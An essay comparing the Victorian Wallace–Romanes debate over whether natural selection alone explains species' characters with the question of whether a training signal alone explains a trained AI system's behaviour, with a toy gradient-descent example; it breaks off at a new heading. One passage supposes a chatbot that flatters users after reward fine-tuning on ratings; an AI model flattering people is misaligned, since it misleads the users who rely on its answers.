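# Wallace's Selectionism, Romanes's Pluralism and the Explanation of Trained AI Systems

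## The nineteenth-century dispute and the question about trained systems

In the 1880s and 1890s British naturalists disagreed about the causes of evolution. Selectionists held that natural selection is the only cause of the characters of species, while pluralists held that it is the main cause but works alongside others. Alfred Russel Wallace (1823–1913), who had discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, was a selectionist, though he made an exception for the human mind. George John Romanes (1848–1894), a physiologist and Darwin's research associate from 1874 until Darwin died, was a pluralist, as Darwin had been.

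A similar question arises about AI systems. Engineers build a modern AI system largely through training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers so that its outputs score better on some measure. The question is whether that measure alone explains how the finished system behaves, or whether the explanation must also include its design, starting state, earlier training and chance. The comparison between the two debates is an analogy, not an established view in either field, and it may fail. It is attractive because biologists have had more than a century to test the two older answers.

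### Natural selection and its rivals

Early in the fifteenth century someone released a rabbit and her young on Porto Santo, an island near Madeira. In *Darwin, and After Darwin* (fourth edition, 1916), Romanes took a description of their wild descendants from Darwin. They were far smaller than ordinary rabbits (a third of the weight according to Romanes, about half according to Wallace in *The Problem of Utility* (1896)). Their backs were redder, and their throats were generally grey instead of white. They had also lost the black on the ear-tips and the upper side of the tail, which is so constant in other wild rabbits that zoologists listed it as a specific character, a feature that distinguishes a species from its close relatives. Darwin thought that most naturalists would have ranked the island rabbits as a separate species if they had not known the history.

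Natural selection could have made the island's rabbits small. Rabbits differ from one another and pass on many of their differences. They also produce far more young than can survive; Wallace estimated that among the higher animals at least nine tenths of each year's young die before maturity. If food on the island ran short every summer and small rabbits got by on less of it, they would have left more offspring than large ones, generation after generation, until the whole population was small. Small size would then have had utility, meaning usefulness for survival or reproduction, now or in the past. The summer famine is invented for this example, and in a great many real cases naturalists could see the character but only guess at its use.

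In *Darwinism* (1889), Wallace claimed to have proved that every character that distinguishes a species is or once was useful, or else accompanies another character that is. He held that the use exists whether or not anyone can see it. The exception for accompanying characters covers correlated traits, which spread along with a favoured trait. He granted in 1896 that useless variations constantly appear in individuals, but he knew of nothing except selection that could spread a character to all the members of a species and to no others.

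The pluralists thought that several other causes could do so:

- The inherited effects of use and disuse are changes that habit makes in an animal's body and that its young then inherit. Romanes, in *Mr. Wallace on Darwinism* (1889), imagined a thousand generations of blacksmiths, the last of whom would have children with somewhat stronger arms than other people's.
- The direct action of climate and food alters bodies without any sorting of the fit from the unfit, as when cayenne pepper in its diet turns a canary red.
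- Sexual selection is the success of some individuals over others in getting mates, either by fighting or, as Darwin believed and Wallace denied, because females prefer the more ornamented males.
- Isolation separates a part of a species whose average happens to differ a little from the rest, after which the two parts breed apart and diverge.
- The laws of growth were Darwin's name for causes inside the organism that nobody could yet identify.

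Any of these is a supplementary cause, a cause that someone proposes in addition to the dominant one.

### Darwin's last word, and the course of the quarrel

Both sides claimed Darwin's support, but Romanes was right about what Darwin believed. Darwin's final text is the sixth edition of the *Origin of Species*, printed in February 1872. He later made only tiny corrections to it, according to Chancellor's *Darwin's Origin of species, sixth edition (1872)*. In its conclusion, Darwin repeated a sentence from the end of the 1859 Introduction: "natural selection has been the main but not the exclusive means of modification." He wrote that use and disuse had aided selection in an important way. The direct action of external conditions, and variations that seemed to arise spontaneously, had been unimportant for adaptive structures, but he now thought he had underrated them as sources of lasting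 change without selection. He also complained of "steady misrepresentation" by people who said he attributed everything to selection.

The collation of editions at Darwin Online shows how this passage changed. In 1859 Darwin wrote that species change by the preservation and accumulation of slight favourable variations, and he named no other cause in that sentence. He added the word "chiefly" in the 1869 edition and the list of additional causes in the 1872 edition. In the preface to *Darwinism*, Wallace wrote that he was taking up Darwin's earlier position, from which Darwin had retreated in response to criticisms that Wallace considered unsound. Wallace claimed to be the advocate of "pure Darwinism", but Romanes replied that the position should be called pure Wallaceism.

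"Sole cause" needs a small qualification. Wallace closed his book by endorsing Darwin's formula that selection is the most important but not the exclusive means of modification. Romanes thought the exception could only be the human faculties, since the other factors Wallace mentioned (variation, heredity, correlation) were conditions or parts of selection itself. By 1896 Wallace allowed that a useless specific character might arise through a rare combination of circumstances, though such cases must be "altogether exceptional". So the remaining disagreement was about how common such characters are and what to presume when a character has no apparent use.

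Until Darwin died in 1882, Wallace was almost alone in his selectionism. Shortly afterwards the German zoologist August Weismann began to publish essays on heredity, in which he denied that animals pass on to their offspring anything they acquire during their lifetimes. If Weismann was right, use and disuse could not be a cause of evolution. Opinion moved quickly towards Wallace. On 6 May 1886 Romanes read his paper *Physiological Selection* to the Linnean Society of London. He argued that natural selection explains adaptations but not, in general, the origin of species, for which he proposed a further cause. Wallace replied that September with an essay titled *Romanes Versus Darwin*. He published *Darwinism* in 1889, and Romanes reviewed it that August. Romanes died in 1894, aged 46, when his long reply to Wallace was mostly in type. Wallace gave his fullest answer two years later, at the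 Linnean Society on 18 June 1896.

### What training does

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network computes an output from its input and a long list of numbers called weights. A large system has many billions of weights. The architecture is the fixed plan of the computation, which determines how many weights there are and how they combine with the input. Before training, the weights start with values that are usually random. A single number called the seed determines these values and the other random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data.

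Training needs a score. In the simplest case the engineers have examples, each an input $x_i$ with a desired output $y_i$, and they define a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the desired ones:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the network's output on example $i$, and $\ell$ for the penalty on that example. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the program calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

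$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the step size. In practice the program uses a small batch of examples at a time, and engineers choose among several refinements of the rule. The rule they choose is called the optimiser.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are usually trained more than once. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. In fine-tuning by reward, the model writes its own answers, and each receives a numerical score, the reward, from people, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or an automatic check. The update then makes highly scored answers more probable. The training signal is the loss or reward, computed on given data, that training pushes a model to improve.

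All of this scoring happens on the training data. Once people use the system, it receives inputs unlike any in that data, and no loss or reward ever scored the outputs it produces for them.

### Two things that "explains" can mean

Gradient descent on the training signal is nearly the whole explanation of what changed a trained network's weights, because the program made every change by that rule. Training differs here from evolution, where the pluralists' causes, such as climate, were rivals to natural selection as explanations of what had altered the animals. Nothing comparable to climate separately alters the weights during a training run.

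One can also ask why the system shows this behaviour rather than another that would have scored as well. A network with two weights illustrates how this question differs from the first. Let its output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and suppose that in every training example the two inputs are equal and the desired output is their common value. The inputs then always occur together, like the shape of a cow and the green behind it in a set of photographs where every cow stands on grass. The loss is zero whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, which infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy. Because the inputs are equal, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its initial value.

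A run that starts at $(0, 0)$ ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$, and one that starts at $(1, -1)$ ends at $(1.5, -0.5)$. The two runs have the same loss at every step. Yet on a new input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, which corresponds to a cow on sand, the first network outputs 0.5 and the second 1.5. The training signal drove every change in both networks, and the difference between them comes from their starting weights. Architecture could have made a difference too, since a network without the second input would have ended at $w_1 = 1$ from any start. A tendency of training to reach some solutions rather than others that score equally well is called implicit bias.

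A defender of the training signal can also use the same toy model. If we add one example in which the inputs differ, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and a desired output of 1, only the weights $(1, 0)$ give zero loss. The starting weights then no longer affect the result, if training runs long enough. Real training sets are vast and varied, and perhaps they leave very few cases in which different weights fit the data equally well.

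The parallel question is whether the training signal explains why a trained system has a given behaviour rather than an available alternative, or whether the explanation must also cite architecture, starting weights, optimiser, earlier training or chance. The training-signal view is that the signal explains all or nearly all of a trained system's behaviour. The several-causes view is that the explanation must include the other factors too. When two behaviours score exactly the same, the score by definition cannot explain why the system has one rather than the other, so nobody can sensibly hold the training-signal view about true ties. Its defenders have to hold that true ties are rare or involve only unimportant behaviours. Wallace was in much the same position with characters that looked useless.

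### Three questions to put to any proposed cause

Naming a cause is easier than showing that it produced the effect. Victorian naturalists called an acceptable cause a *vera causa*, or true cause, and they readily denied that status to causes their colleagues favoured. Wallace denied it to isolation. Romanes reported that the botanist George Henslow thought the evidence insufficient to grant it even to natural selection. Meeting the standard requires showing that the cause exists, that it could produce an effect of this kind, and that it did produce the effect in question.

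The debate over the Porto Santo rabbits stalled at the third question, whether climate had altered these particular animals. Everyone agreed that climate exists and that it can alter an individual animal. Darwin had seen two of the rabbits alive at the Zoological Gardens in London, with the island colouring, and four years later he received the body of one. Its ears and tail had regained their dark fur and its coat was much less red. Romanes took this as conclusive. He argued that a rabbit cannot undo centuries of natural selection within its own lifetime, so the island's climate must have produced the colour directly. Wallace replied that the animal might have lost its longer, tinted hairs in its last illness, that nobody had recorded a gradual change or reported on the second rabbit, and that Darwin had noted no recovery in the small size or the peculiar skull. The objection about hair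 is a guess, but the others are fair, and one rabbit is weak evidence for a general claim about species. It doesn't support Wallace's side either, since nobody had shown that the red coat was useful on the island.

The questions apply to the dominant cause as much as to its rivals, and they apply to trained systems in the same way. Suppose a chatbot gives flattering answers and its makers fine-tuned it on users' ratings. The reward exists, and a reward for answers that please people could certainly produce flattery. To establish whether it did so here, someone would have to collect more facts, beginning with how much the model flattered people before the fine-tuning.

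## Wallace's case for natural selection alone

In an 1867 essay on mimicry, Wallace wrote that no organ, marking, instinct or habit can exist unless it is, or once was, useful to the individuals or races that have it. He called this a necessary deduction from the theory of natural selection, but he did not set out the best evidence for it until almost twenty years later. When he quoted the passage in 1896, he admitted that he had put the principle "perhaps a little too absolutely", but by then he had spent a decade supplying premises for it.

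### Variation, death and slight advantages

Wallace's argument starts from how much the members of a species differ. Darwin had often added the proviso that selection can do nothing unless suitable variations occur, and Wallace thought Darwin did so only because he lacked measurements of variation. The American naturalist J. A. Allen supplied these by measuring twenty to sixty or more specimens of each of many North American bird species. He found that birds of the same species and sex, from the same place, ordinarily varied by 15 to 20 per cent in size.

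In 1886 Wallace turned Allen's tables into diagrams and saw that the parts of a bird also varied independently, so that a long wing could go with a short tail or a long one. Among twenty-five myrtle warblers, the second-longest wing feather could be the second, third, fourth or fifth from the outer edge. For every part he looked at, about 10 to 20 per cent of the birds were well to one side of the average. Romanes had objected that a new variation would be so rare that crossing with ordinary individuals would dilute it away, but Allen's figures implied that a new form would not have to start from one odd individual.

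The next premise is the heavy death rate among the young. With so much weeding, Wallace argued, selection will almost certainly preserve even a very slight character, provided that it affects an animal's safety now and then. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose that a variant breeds true and that its bearers leave $1+s$ offspring for every one that the others leave. If $p_t$ is the variant's share of the population after $t$ generations, and we ignore chance, then

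$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = (1+s)^t\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

If a variant has an advantage of one per cent ($s = 0.01$) and starts in one individual in a thousand, it spreads to half the population in about 700 generations and to 999 individuals in a thousand in about 1,400.

But a high death rate does not by itself give any variant an advantage. If a late frost kills nine nestlings in ten regardless of wing length, wing length stays the same. Wallace partly recognized this. The anatomist St George Mivart had pointed to maimed and malformed animals that had plainly lived for some time, including a stoat with one foot. Wallace replied in 1889 that the struggle for existence is intermittent and very irregular, and that the one-footed stoat would be among the first to die when food ran short. He was surely right about a missing foot, but most of the disputed characters were more like a slightly longer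 feather, whose effect on survival is much less obvious.

### Uses for characters that looked useless

The premises so far show that selection can spread a useful character, but not that every specific character is useful. To support that further claim, Wallace relied partly on cases in which characters once thought useless were found to have a use. Botanists had seen no purpose in the variety of flower shapes, then found that in many cases the shape helps insects to fertilise the plant. Spines, hairs and sticky secretions turned out to keep unwelcome insects away from the flowers. Brightly coloured caterpillars and butterflies were a puzzle, since their colours ought to attract predators, until experiments showed that whole families of conspicuous insects taste or smell so bad that predators refuse them. Other colours that look meaningless in museum specimens turned out to camouflage the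 living insect when it rests on bark or dead leaves.

Wallace took one example from the zoologist Karl Semper. The scales of some reptiles carry fine ridges, spikes and warts that look purely ornamental but are partly the remains of microscopic hairs. These hairs form under the old skin and lift it off when the animal moults. Similar hairs help crayfish shed their shells.

The inference from these successes to the unsolved cases is reasonable but not very strong. Naturalists seldom publish their failed searches for a use, so nobody knew how often such searches succeeded. Some of the proposed uses were also only guesses. For example, Romanes had mentioned that some cats bury their droppings, and Wallace suggested that the smell might otherwise warn prey away.

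Wallace himself raised a harder difficulty. Camouflage explains why desert animals are sandy, but not why each species of sandy antelope has its own white patches. He proposed that the patches are recognition marks, distinctive features by which animals identify their own kind, and that they let a stray antelope find its herd. The idea came from Darwin's remark that the rabbit's white tail makes it an easy target as it runs for its burrow. Wallace could not believe that such a trait would survive selection without some larger benefit, and proposed that the tail guides other rabbits, especially the young, to safety at dusk. By 1896 he had also proposed that recognition marks keep a newly forming species from mating with the parent stock.

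Recognition marks greatly extended what Wallace could explain by selection, because nearly any visible difference between closely related species could be one. If antelopes need a distinctive mark, selection explains why they have one. But a patch on the flank would serve as well as a patch on the rump, so the need for recognition does not explain why one species has a flank patch and its neighbour a rump patch. That may have depended on which variation appeared first.

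Wallace also argued that natural selection overrides weaker causes of evolution. In *Fundamental Problems*, the fourteenth chapter of *Darwinism*, he allowed that the environment or the laws of growth might start a new structure. But he held that the structure would vary from its first appearance and selection would act on it, so the other causes worked "in entire subordination" to selection. This argument applies only to structures that affect survival, because selection cannot act on structures that make no difference to it, and how common such structures are was the point in dispute.

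### The challenge about useless characters

Wallace's best argument concerns what could turn a useless individual variation into a specific character, and it does not depend on finding uses. The cause would have to spread the feature to every individual of the species. It would also have to stop acting at the species' boundary, so that the feature disappeared from any part of the species that changed into a new one. Wallace maintained in 1896 that nobody had shown, "even hypothetically", how known causes could do this.

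Selection can spread a useful character through a species. In the formula above, a variant's share of the population rises towards 100% whenever $s$ is greater than zero. If part of the species then takes up a new way of life, selection can replace the character with another in that part. For a useless character, $s$ is zero, so its share of the population does not change.

Darwin had offered an answer, in passages that Wallace had overlooked in 1889 and found only when Romanes quoted them. Darwin wrote that each small variation must have some cause, and that if this unknown cause acted persistently, every individual of the species would almost certainly change in the same way. Wallace objected that the same cause gives the same result only when it acts on the same material, and the members of a species differ in parentage, age and circumstances. Taken alone, this objection is too strong,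 because canaries also differ from one another, yet cayenne pepper can still redden them. His argument from experience was better. If external conditions often gave a whole population a permanent, useless character, gardeners who brought in foreign plants should have seen it constantly. A new feature would appear in every plant at once, and nobody could breed it out, because no plant would lack it. Wallace asked whether anyone had ever noticed this happening.

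He then took up the particular causes that Romanes had listed:

- Climate and food alter individuals, but nobody had proved that the alterations are hereditary. Where the animals of a region change colour with the climate, the change might be camouflage.
- Sexual selection produces weapons or ornaments that help their owners to get mates, so they are useful characters and the process is a form of natural selection.
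- Isolation begins with a few individuals whose average differs only slightly from that of the species, and nothing in isolation itself enlarges the difference. Yet the birds and butterflies of the West Indian and Malay islands are as distinct from one another as allied species on a continent.
- The laws of growth might account for the basic structure of a class or an order, but not for what separates one species from the next.

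Wallace had trouble with sexual selection. He denied female choice and had attributed the ornaments to the males' surplus energy. Romanes pointed out that plumes with this origin would be useless specific characters, which Wallace said could not exist. Wallace conceded that this was a good point against him and revised his argument. He now said that surplus energy started the plumes and that they served from the beginning as recognition marks for telling species apart.

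Some of Wallace's biologist friends suggested a more ingenious way for a useless feature to become a specific character, one that distinguishes a species. The feature might appear in some unusually vigorous individuals and spread by interbreeding until it marked a local variety. If the rest of the species later died out, the feature would then mark the whole species. Wallace agreed that this could happen and looked for examples. He asked two experienced botanists for well-marked British plant varieties that occupy a large area where the parent form is absent. They suggested several, withdrew nearly all of them on reflection, and ended with one bramble, *Rubus radula*. Its typical form is common in the Midlands, but another variety replaces it in the south and south-west. Wallace added that most botanists would think brambles an unsafe basis for any conclusion.

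In 1889 Wallace made a related argument about constancy. A useless character should be unstable because nothing removes departures from it, so a character that is the same in every individual would be a sign of selection. The fleshy appendages that hang from the jaws of Normandy pigs, which Romanes had relied on, fit this argument. They appear in only some piglets of a litter, and sometimes on only one side of the face. The argument assumes that heredity cannot keep a character constant without selection, and nobody in the 1880s could know whether that was true.

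Wallace's challenge was a good reply to the pluralists of his day, who had named causes without showing that any of them could make a useless character spread through a species. But it is an argument by elimination, and it fails if the list of causes is incomplete. Wallace's list lacked genetic drift, the chance changes in frequency that biologists later offered as an answer to him. Half of the challenge, explaining why a useless character should vanish when a new species branches off, was also easier to meet than he supposed, because the problem arises only if the character is older than the branching. If the character spreads through one species after the two have stopped interbreeding, it never enters the other.

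### From "must" to "strictly correlated"

In its final form, Wallace's thesis was that each specific character is useful, was once useful, or is "strictly correlated" with a character that is or was. The clause about correlation had appeared in his earlier writings, and he explained in a footnote that repeating it every time was cumbersome. The main change since 1867 was that he had dropped the word "must" and now claimed only "an overwhelming probability" for the thesis.

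Correlated traits do exist. In 1886 Wallace had collected cases from Darwin for a separate argument about sterility. Farmers in part of Virginia kept only black pigs because a poisonous root harmed other pigs but not black ones. Farmers in a district of Italy kept black sheep because a local plant poisoned white ones. If wild pigs had lived on the same ground as the Virginia pigs, selection would have made them black even though being black did not itself help them.

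Wallace used the idea of correlation too loosely. In a footnote he returned to his friends' story of the useless feature in vigorous individuals. If the feature survives because its owners are vigorous, he wrote, then it is correlated with a useful character. He thus counted his friends' intended exception as an instance of his rule. But nothing in the story connects the feature to vigour except that the same animals happened to have both. Every surviving species has something useful about it, so in this sense of "correlated" all of its characters qualify, which makes the thesis impossible to refute and almost empty.

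The thesis can be tested if correlation is meant in the strict sense, where the way the body grows means that one trait brings the other with it. A breeder can try to separate the two traits, and a naturalist can measure whether they vary together. Wallace's own evidence weighed against the thesis. He had concluded from Allen's birds that there was in general "no fixed correlation" between external parts, though some showed a tendency to it. He needed that independence for the first step of his argument, so that the combination of traits required for selection would always be available. But the more freely the parts vary, the fewer useless characters can spread by strict correlation.

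Wallace also had other answers to apparent counterexamples. Romanes held that cave animals lose their colour in the dark without any benefit to themselves. Wallace replied that the *Proteus*, a pale cave salamander, darkens when kept in the light, so its whiteness is not a specific character. He added that permanent whiteness might have helped mates find each other in caves that were not yet completely dark, and that later, in full darkness, the animals would have had too little food to spare any for pigment. Each suggestion is possible, but together they make it hard to imagine a cave animal that would count against his view. Romanes accused him of arguing in a circle.

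The statistician Francis Galton thought he had found a character that neither natural nor sexual selection could explain. Stack (2024), in *Alfred Russel Wallace's Darwinian opposition to eugenics*, quotes an 1890 letter in which Galton told Wallace that fingerprint patterns are probably hereditary but are not correlated with any other trait that he could find. He had compared people of different classes and had taken prints from some eighty severely disabled patients in an asylum. Wallace told him that Galton's deduction was all wrong. On his own definition, Wallace had at least one good reply, since the patterns differ from person to person and so do not mark off a species. Still, Galton's evidence was of the right kind, because he had looked for correlations instead of assuming them.

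Wallace was inconsistent about the burden of proof. In 1887, in one of his *Letters to "Nature" Regarding George Romanes's Theory of Physiological Selection*, he complained that Romanes wanted everyone to accept the uselessness of specific characters until someone proved a use in every case. He was right to refuse that, but by 1896 he was asking for something similar in favour of usefulness, on the ground that nobody can know for certain that a character has always been useless. Naturalists could test the claim about rival causes, however, and Wallace wanted the tests done. Stack recounts that in 1891 Wallace pressed Galton to set up an institute for experiments in heredity, and sketched about a dozen sets of experiments. Galton foresaw practical difficulties, such as agreeing on experiments that both sides would accept, and nothing came of the plan at the time.

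### Weismann and the removal of rivals

Wallace only later came to doubt that animals pass on traits they acquire. In 1868 he was delighted with Darwin's theory of pangenesis, which held that every part of the body sheds particles that collect in the reproductive organs, so that a change in the body can reach the offspring. He wrote that he could never give the theory up unless someone positively disproved it, which he thought impossible. Galton then transfused blood between rabbits to test whether it carried the particles, and found no trace of them in the young. Wallace later called this "the very disproof I had thought impossible".

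August Weismann completed the change with his theory that the hereditary material, the germ-plasm, passes from one generation of reproductive cells to the next, and that the body grows from it but does not alter it. A blacksmith's exercise changes his arms but not his germ-plasm. If this is so, use and disuse and the direct action of climate and food can explain little of evolution, because their effects cannot build up over generations. Weismann also explained how disused organs could decline without acquired inheritance, by a process he called panmixia. Once an organ has become useless, selection stops removing the individuals in which it is poorly formed, and its average quality declines. According to Stack, Wallace thought that panmixia, together with Galton's work on how the children of exceptional parents fall back towards the average, fully answered the philosopher Herbert Spencer,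 the best-known defender of acquired inheritance in Britain.

In 1893 Weismann published an essay whose title proclaimed the all-sufficiency of natural selection. He had given reasons to reject the inheritance of acquired characters, the rival explanation Darwin had valued most, and this strengthened Wallace's argument by elimination. But rejecting that explanation does not show that the characters once attributed to it are useful, since they may have a cause nobody has yet thought of.

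Weismann soon proposed a further mechanism in *On Germinal Selection as a Source of Definite Variation*. He argued that once selection intervenes, something inside the germ-plasm makes a variation keep increasing in the same direction. Wallace welcomed the idea in a note added to his 1896 paper. He thought it could explain why the ornaments of male birds grow far beyond what is useful for recognition, almost to the point of doing harm. He doesn't seem to have noticed how much he was conceding. On this account, selection may start such an ornament, but an internal cause makes it grow beyond its usefulness, which is close to what a pluralist would have said.

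### The exception for the human mind

Wallace included the human body in his account. In *Darwinism Applied to Man*, the last chapter of his 1889 book, he listed the remnants of a tail under the skin, the useless and sometimes fatal appendix, and seven muscular variations found in one man, each matching a muscle found in apes. He thought it almost inconceivable that such a body had a separate origin. If it had, all these signs of shared ancestry would be deceptive, and he refused to believe that careful study of nature leads to falsehood.

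Wallace made an exception for the human mind because a character spreads by natural selection only if it helps its owners to survive or reproduce at the time. In *Darwinism Applied to Man* he argued that mathematical ability had played no part in early peoples' struggles with wild animals, the weather or one another, or in their migrations and conquests, so natural selection could not have produced it. He thought the same of musical and artistic talent.

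An 1891 review, *A. R. Wallace's "Darwinism"*, also summarises what Wallace called an independent proof. He argued that traits established by selection belong to the whole species. But two mathematics masters at a public school estimated that fewer than one boy in a hundred had real mathematical ability. Artistic ability seemed about as rare, and the gifted few far surpassed everyone else.

Wallace attributed the faculties to an "influx" from a spiritual world instead of to selection. He compared this influx to the ice age, which had intervened among geological causes already at work. Ritchie (1890) remarked in *Natural Selection* that Wallace considered himself driven to this explanation because selection could not account for the faculties. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould later argued that strict selectionism itself forced Wallace to make this exception. A pluralist who finds a faculty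 with no past use can look for another natural cause, but Wallace had declared that no other natural cause existed.

The dates partly support Gould, since Wallace laid down the principle of utility in 1867 and published *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* in 1870. They fit less well with the idea that he had no natural causes left to appeal to. As late as 1868 he was still enthusiastic about pangenesis, and he could have supposed that generations of mental exercise had shaped the mind.

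Wallace's principles also did not force him to conclude that the mathematical faculty had a spiritual origin. A brain that selection had enlarged for hunting, planning and talking might be able to do geometry as well, and the faculty would then be a correlated trait, which his rule allowed. The school figures are evidence against strict correlation, because a trait that always accompanies a universal character should itself be universal. But if only one person in a hundred has the faculty, it is not a specific character and the rule does not apply to it, since Wallace never demanded a use for every individual variation. He might still have wondered why the variation was so large, but its size alone would not show that it had a spiritual origin.

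Gould's diagnosis therefore explains why Wallace found the mathematical faculty such a problem, but not why he chose the solution he did. Wallace's spiritualism explains more of that choice. In 1874, when Galton asked him about the best mediums in London, he recommended one in Southampton Row. He refused to call isolation a true cause because nobody had shown that it could produce the effect, but he did not apply the same standard to spiritual influx, which nobody had shown could produce mathematicians.

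## Romanes's case for several causes

The second volume of *Darwin, and After Darwin* came out in 1895. Near the beginning, Romanes set Darwin's theory and Wallace's side by side in two columns. In shortened form, the main entries were these:

| Question | Darwin | Wallace |
|---|---|---|
| How much has natural selection done? | It is the main means of change, humans included | It is the sole means of change, humans excepted |
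| Did use and disuse help? | Evidence must decide | Impossible from the outset |
| Does every specific character come from selection? | No | Necessarily |
| Could sexual selection or any other supplementary cause have helped? | Evidence must decide | Ruled out |
| Does selection make species sterile with one another? | It cannot | It probably does |

Romanes traced all the later rows to the first. On his account, Darwin wanted to find out in each case whether some further cause had contributed, while Wallace thought this unnecessary.

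This is only partly fair to Wallace. In 1889 he repeated Darwin's formula that selection is "not the exclusive" means of change, though Romanes had good reason to think he was excepting only the human mind. More importantly, Wallace had not always ruled out use and disuse, and he gave up pangenesis only after Galton's experiments on rabbits, so evidence changed his mind. But the right-hand column fits other things he wrote. In 1867 he called the usefulness of every character a "necessary deduction" from the theory. According to *Mr. Wallace on Darwinism*, he also argued that even if the effects of use were hereditary, they would never matter, because selection would make the same changes faster. That is a reason for dismissing a cause without examining the evidence for it. Wallace softened this to a probability only in 1896, after Romanes's death.

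### Supreme but not unique

Romanes thought that Wallace had conflated two claims. He wrote in *Mr. Wallace on Darwinism* that nobody still disputed that natural selection was "supreme" among the causes of organic change, but that this did not make it "unique". Other causes cannot establish changes that selection eliminates, but they can still act where selection does not prevent them.

His first illustration of this was poor. He supposed that selection can build a structure only if every small improvement along the way decides whether the animals that have it live or die, and that use and disuse could supply the improvements too slight to do so. But a one per cent advantage can spread through a species even though it makes no difference to the fate of most of the animals that have it.

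Herbert Spencer raised a harder case. For an antelope to become a giraffe, its forequarters must rise while its hindquarters taper, and thousands of bones, muscles and other parts must change to match. If each change is useless without the others, selection can favor them only once they happen to occur together in one animal. Wallace replied that breeders had repeatedly produced such combinations. Romanes answered that a breeder can keep an animal for one promising feature and combine it with another by a later mating, while natural selection preserves only what is already useful. This distinction is sound, but it is doubtful that each change is useless without the others, since a slightly longer neck might be of some use on ordinary shoulders.

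Romanes had a better argument about what natural selection explains. He held that it is a theory of adaptations, and only incidentally a theory of species. A bird's wing developed through a long succession of species and now belongs to a whole class of animals, so it no longer distinguishes any one of them. He compared species to successive crops of leaves, and adaptations to the branches that go on growing. He also pointed out that T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, took a middle position, that every species needs at least one useful peculiarity but can have any number of indifferent ones with it. If that is possible, selection could have produced every species without producing every specific character, so Wallace needed a separate argument about characters.

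Wallace challenged others to name a cause that could spread a useless character through a species. Romanes gave a general answer. He argued that selection removes harmful characters but does not act on indifferent ones, so it does not prevent another cause from establishing them. He added, as Darwin had said, that any cause acting persistently on the whole species can make a character stable.

Romanes took his examples from domestic animals. Wild ducks that bred in St James's Park in London lost their proper plumage after a few generations, which he thought was too short a time for selection to have caused the change. The niata cattle of the River Plate had short, upturned faces, and almost no bone in their skulls had the usual shape. They had existed for at least a century, and niata parents always had niata calves. In a drought, ordinary cattle survived by browsing on twigs and reeds, but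 the niatas did this badly because their lips did not meet. Without human care they would have died out, so these constant, inherited characters were certainly not useful.

The cattle are a good answer to Wallace's claim that useless characters must be unstable, but they do not meet the rest of his challenge. Romanes himself thought the breed had probably begun as a single freak that settlers isolated and multiplied. If so, heredity kept the skull constant but people spread it, and in the wild something else would have to spread it.

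One candidate cause was climate. Among the evidence Romanes took from Darwin was the botanist Thomas Meehan's comparison of 29 kinds of American trees with their nearest European relatives. With very few exceptions, the American trees' leaves turned brighter colours and fell earlier, and their buds and seeds were smaller. These differences were probably hereditary, since the trees all grew close together in similar conditions. Darwin thought the differences could hardly be useful to so many unrelated trees and attributed them to the long action of a different climate. But a shared climate could also cause selection to favour the same changes in unrelated trees. Dropping leaves early, for example, might well help where frosts come early. Both sides would therefore have expected the American trees to differ from their European relatives in similar ways.

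### Circular reasoning and the kangaroos

Romanes also accused Wallace of reasoning in a circle. Naturalists infer natural selection from the many characters that are visibly useful. When a character has no visible use, Wallace says it must have one because natural selection produced it. In a reply to his critics in January 1887, Romanes compared this to arguing that, because railway accidents cause many deaths, they must cause every unexplained death.

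The comparison is unfair in one respect, because everybody knows that people die of other things, whereas Wallace denied that anyone had shown another cause of specific characters. The charge of circularity is sound against the "necessary deduction" of 1867. It is weaker against the probability that Wallace claimed in 1896, because reasoning from examined cases to unexamined ones is not circular. Such reasoning is only as reliable as the sample, though, and Wallace's sample left out the failed searches.

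Romanes conceded that, because selection is the main cause of change, a naturalist may expect a character to be useful even when no use is visible, and may let that expectation guide research. He thought Darwin and Wallace had both done this with brilliant success. He objected only to making the expectation a universal rule.

Romanes made a count to find out how much this rule had to cover. He chose genera of birds and mammals that contained many well-described species, and considered only differences of colour, where he thought an unknown use least likely. He listed the differences that might conceivably be useful in one column and those for which he could imagine no use in another. The second column was always much longer. He gave figures for the kangaroos of the genus *Macropus*, working from the zoologist Oldfield Thomas's descriptions. The 23 species had 474 diagnostic peculiarities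 of shading, an average of between 20 and 21 each, and he could not suggest a use for any of them. He ruled out camouflage because he believed kangaroos had no carnivorous enemies, apparently overlooking the dingo. He ruled out recognition marks because the species differ more conspicuously in size and form than in shade.

The count depends on which uses one naturalist could imagine while reading a book of descriptions. A botanist who had counted the useful features of flower shapes before anyone studied insect visitors might also have found none. The 474 differences are also not 474 independent pieces of evidence, because one change in pigment might alter the shade of the back, flanks and tail together. Wallace did not discuss the count in his 1896 paper, but his general reply there, that we can never know a character to be useless, would apply to it. Romanes had expected such a reply, and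 wrote that no number of such cases, even in the thousands, would move an opponent who was already convinced on general grounds.

Even so, the count shows that nobody had observed a use for most of the small differences between related species, so Wallace's claim about them was a presumption. He had come close to admitting this in his 1886 reply to Romanes, where he blamed "our extreme ignorance, in the great majority of cases," of how allied species live.

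Romanes cited the ornithologist Charles Dixon, who had spent five years studying the birds of Europe and northern Asia. Dixon found that trivial, apparently useless differences in plumage usually went with isolation or a slight difference of climate. If isolation can produce such differences by itself, they should also appear between separated groups whose surroundings are the same.

### Gulick's snails

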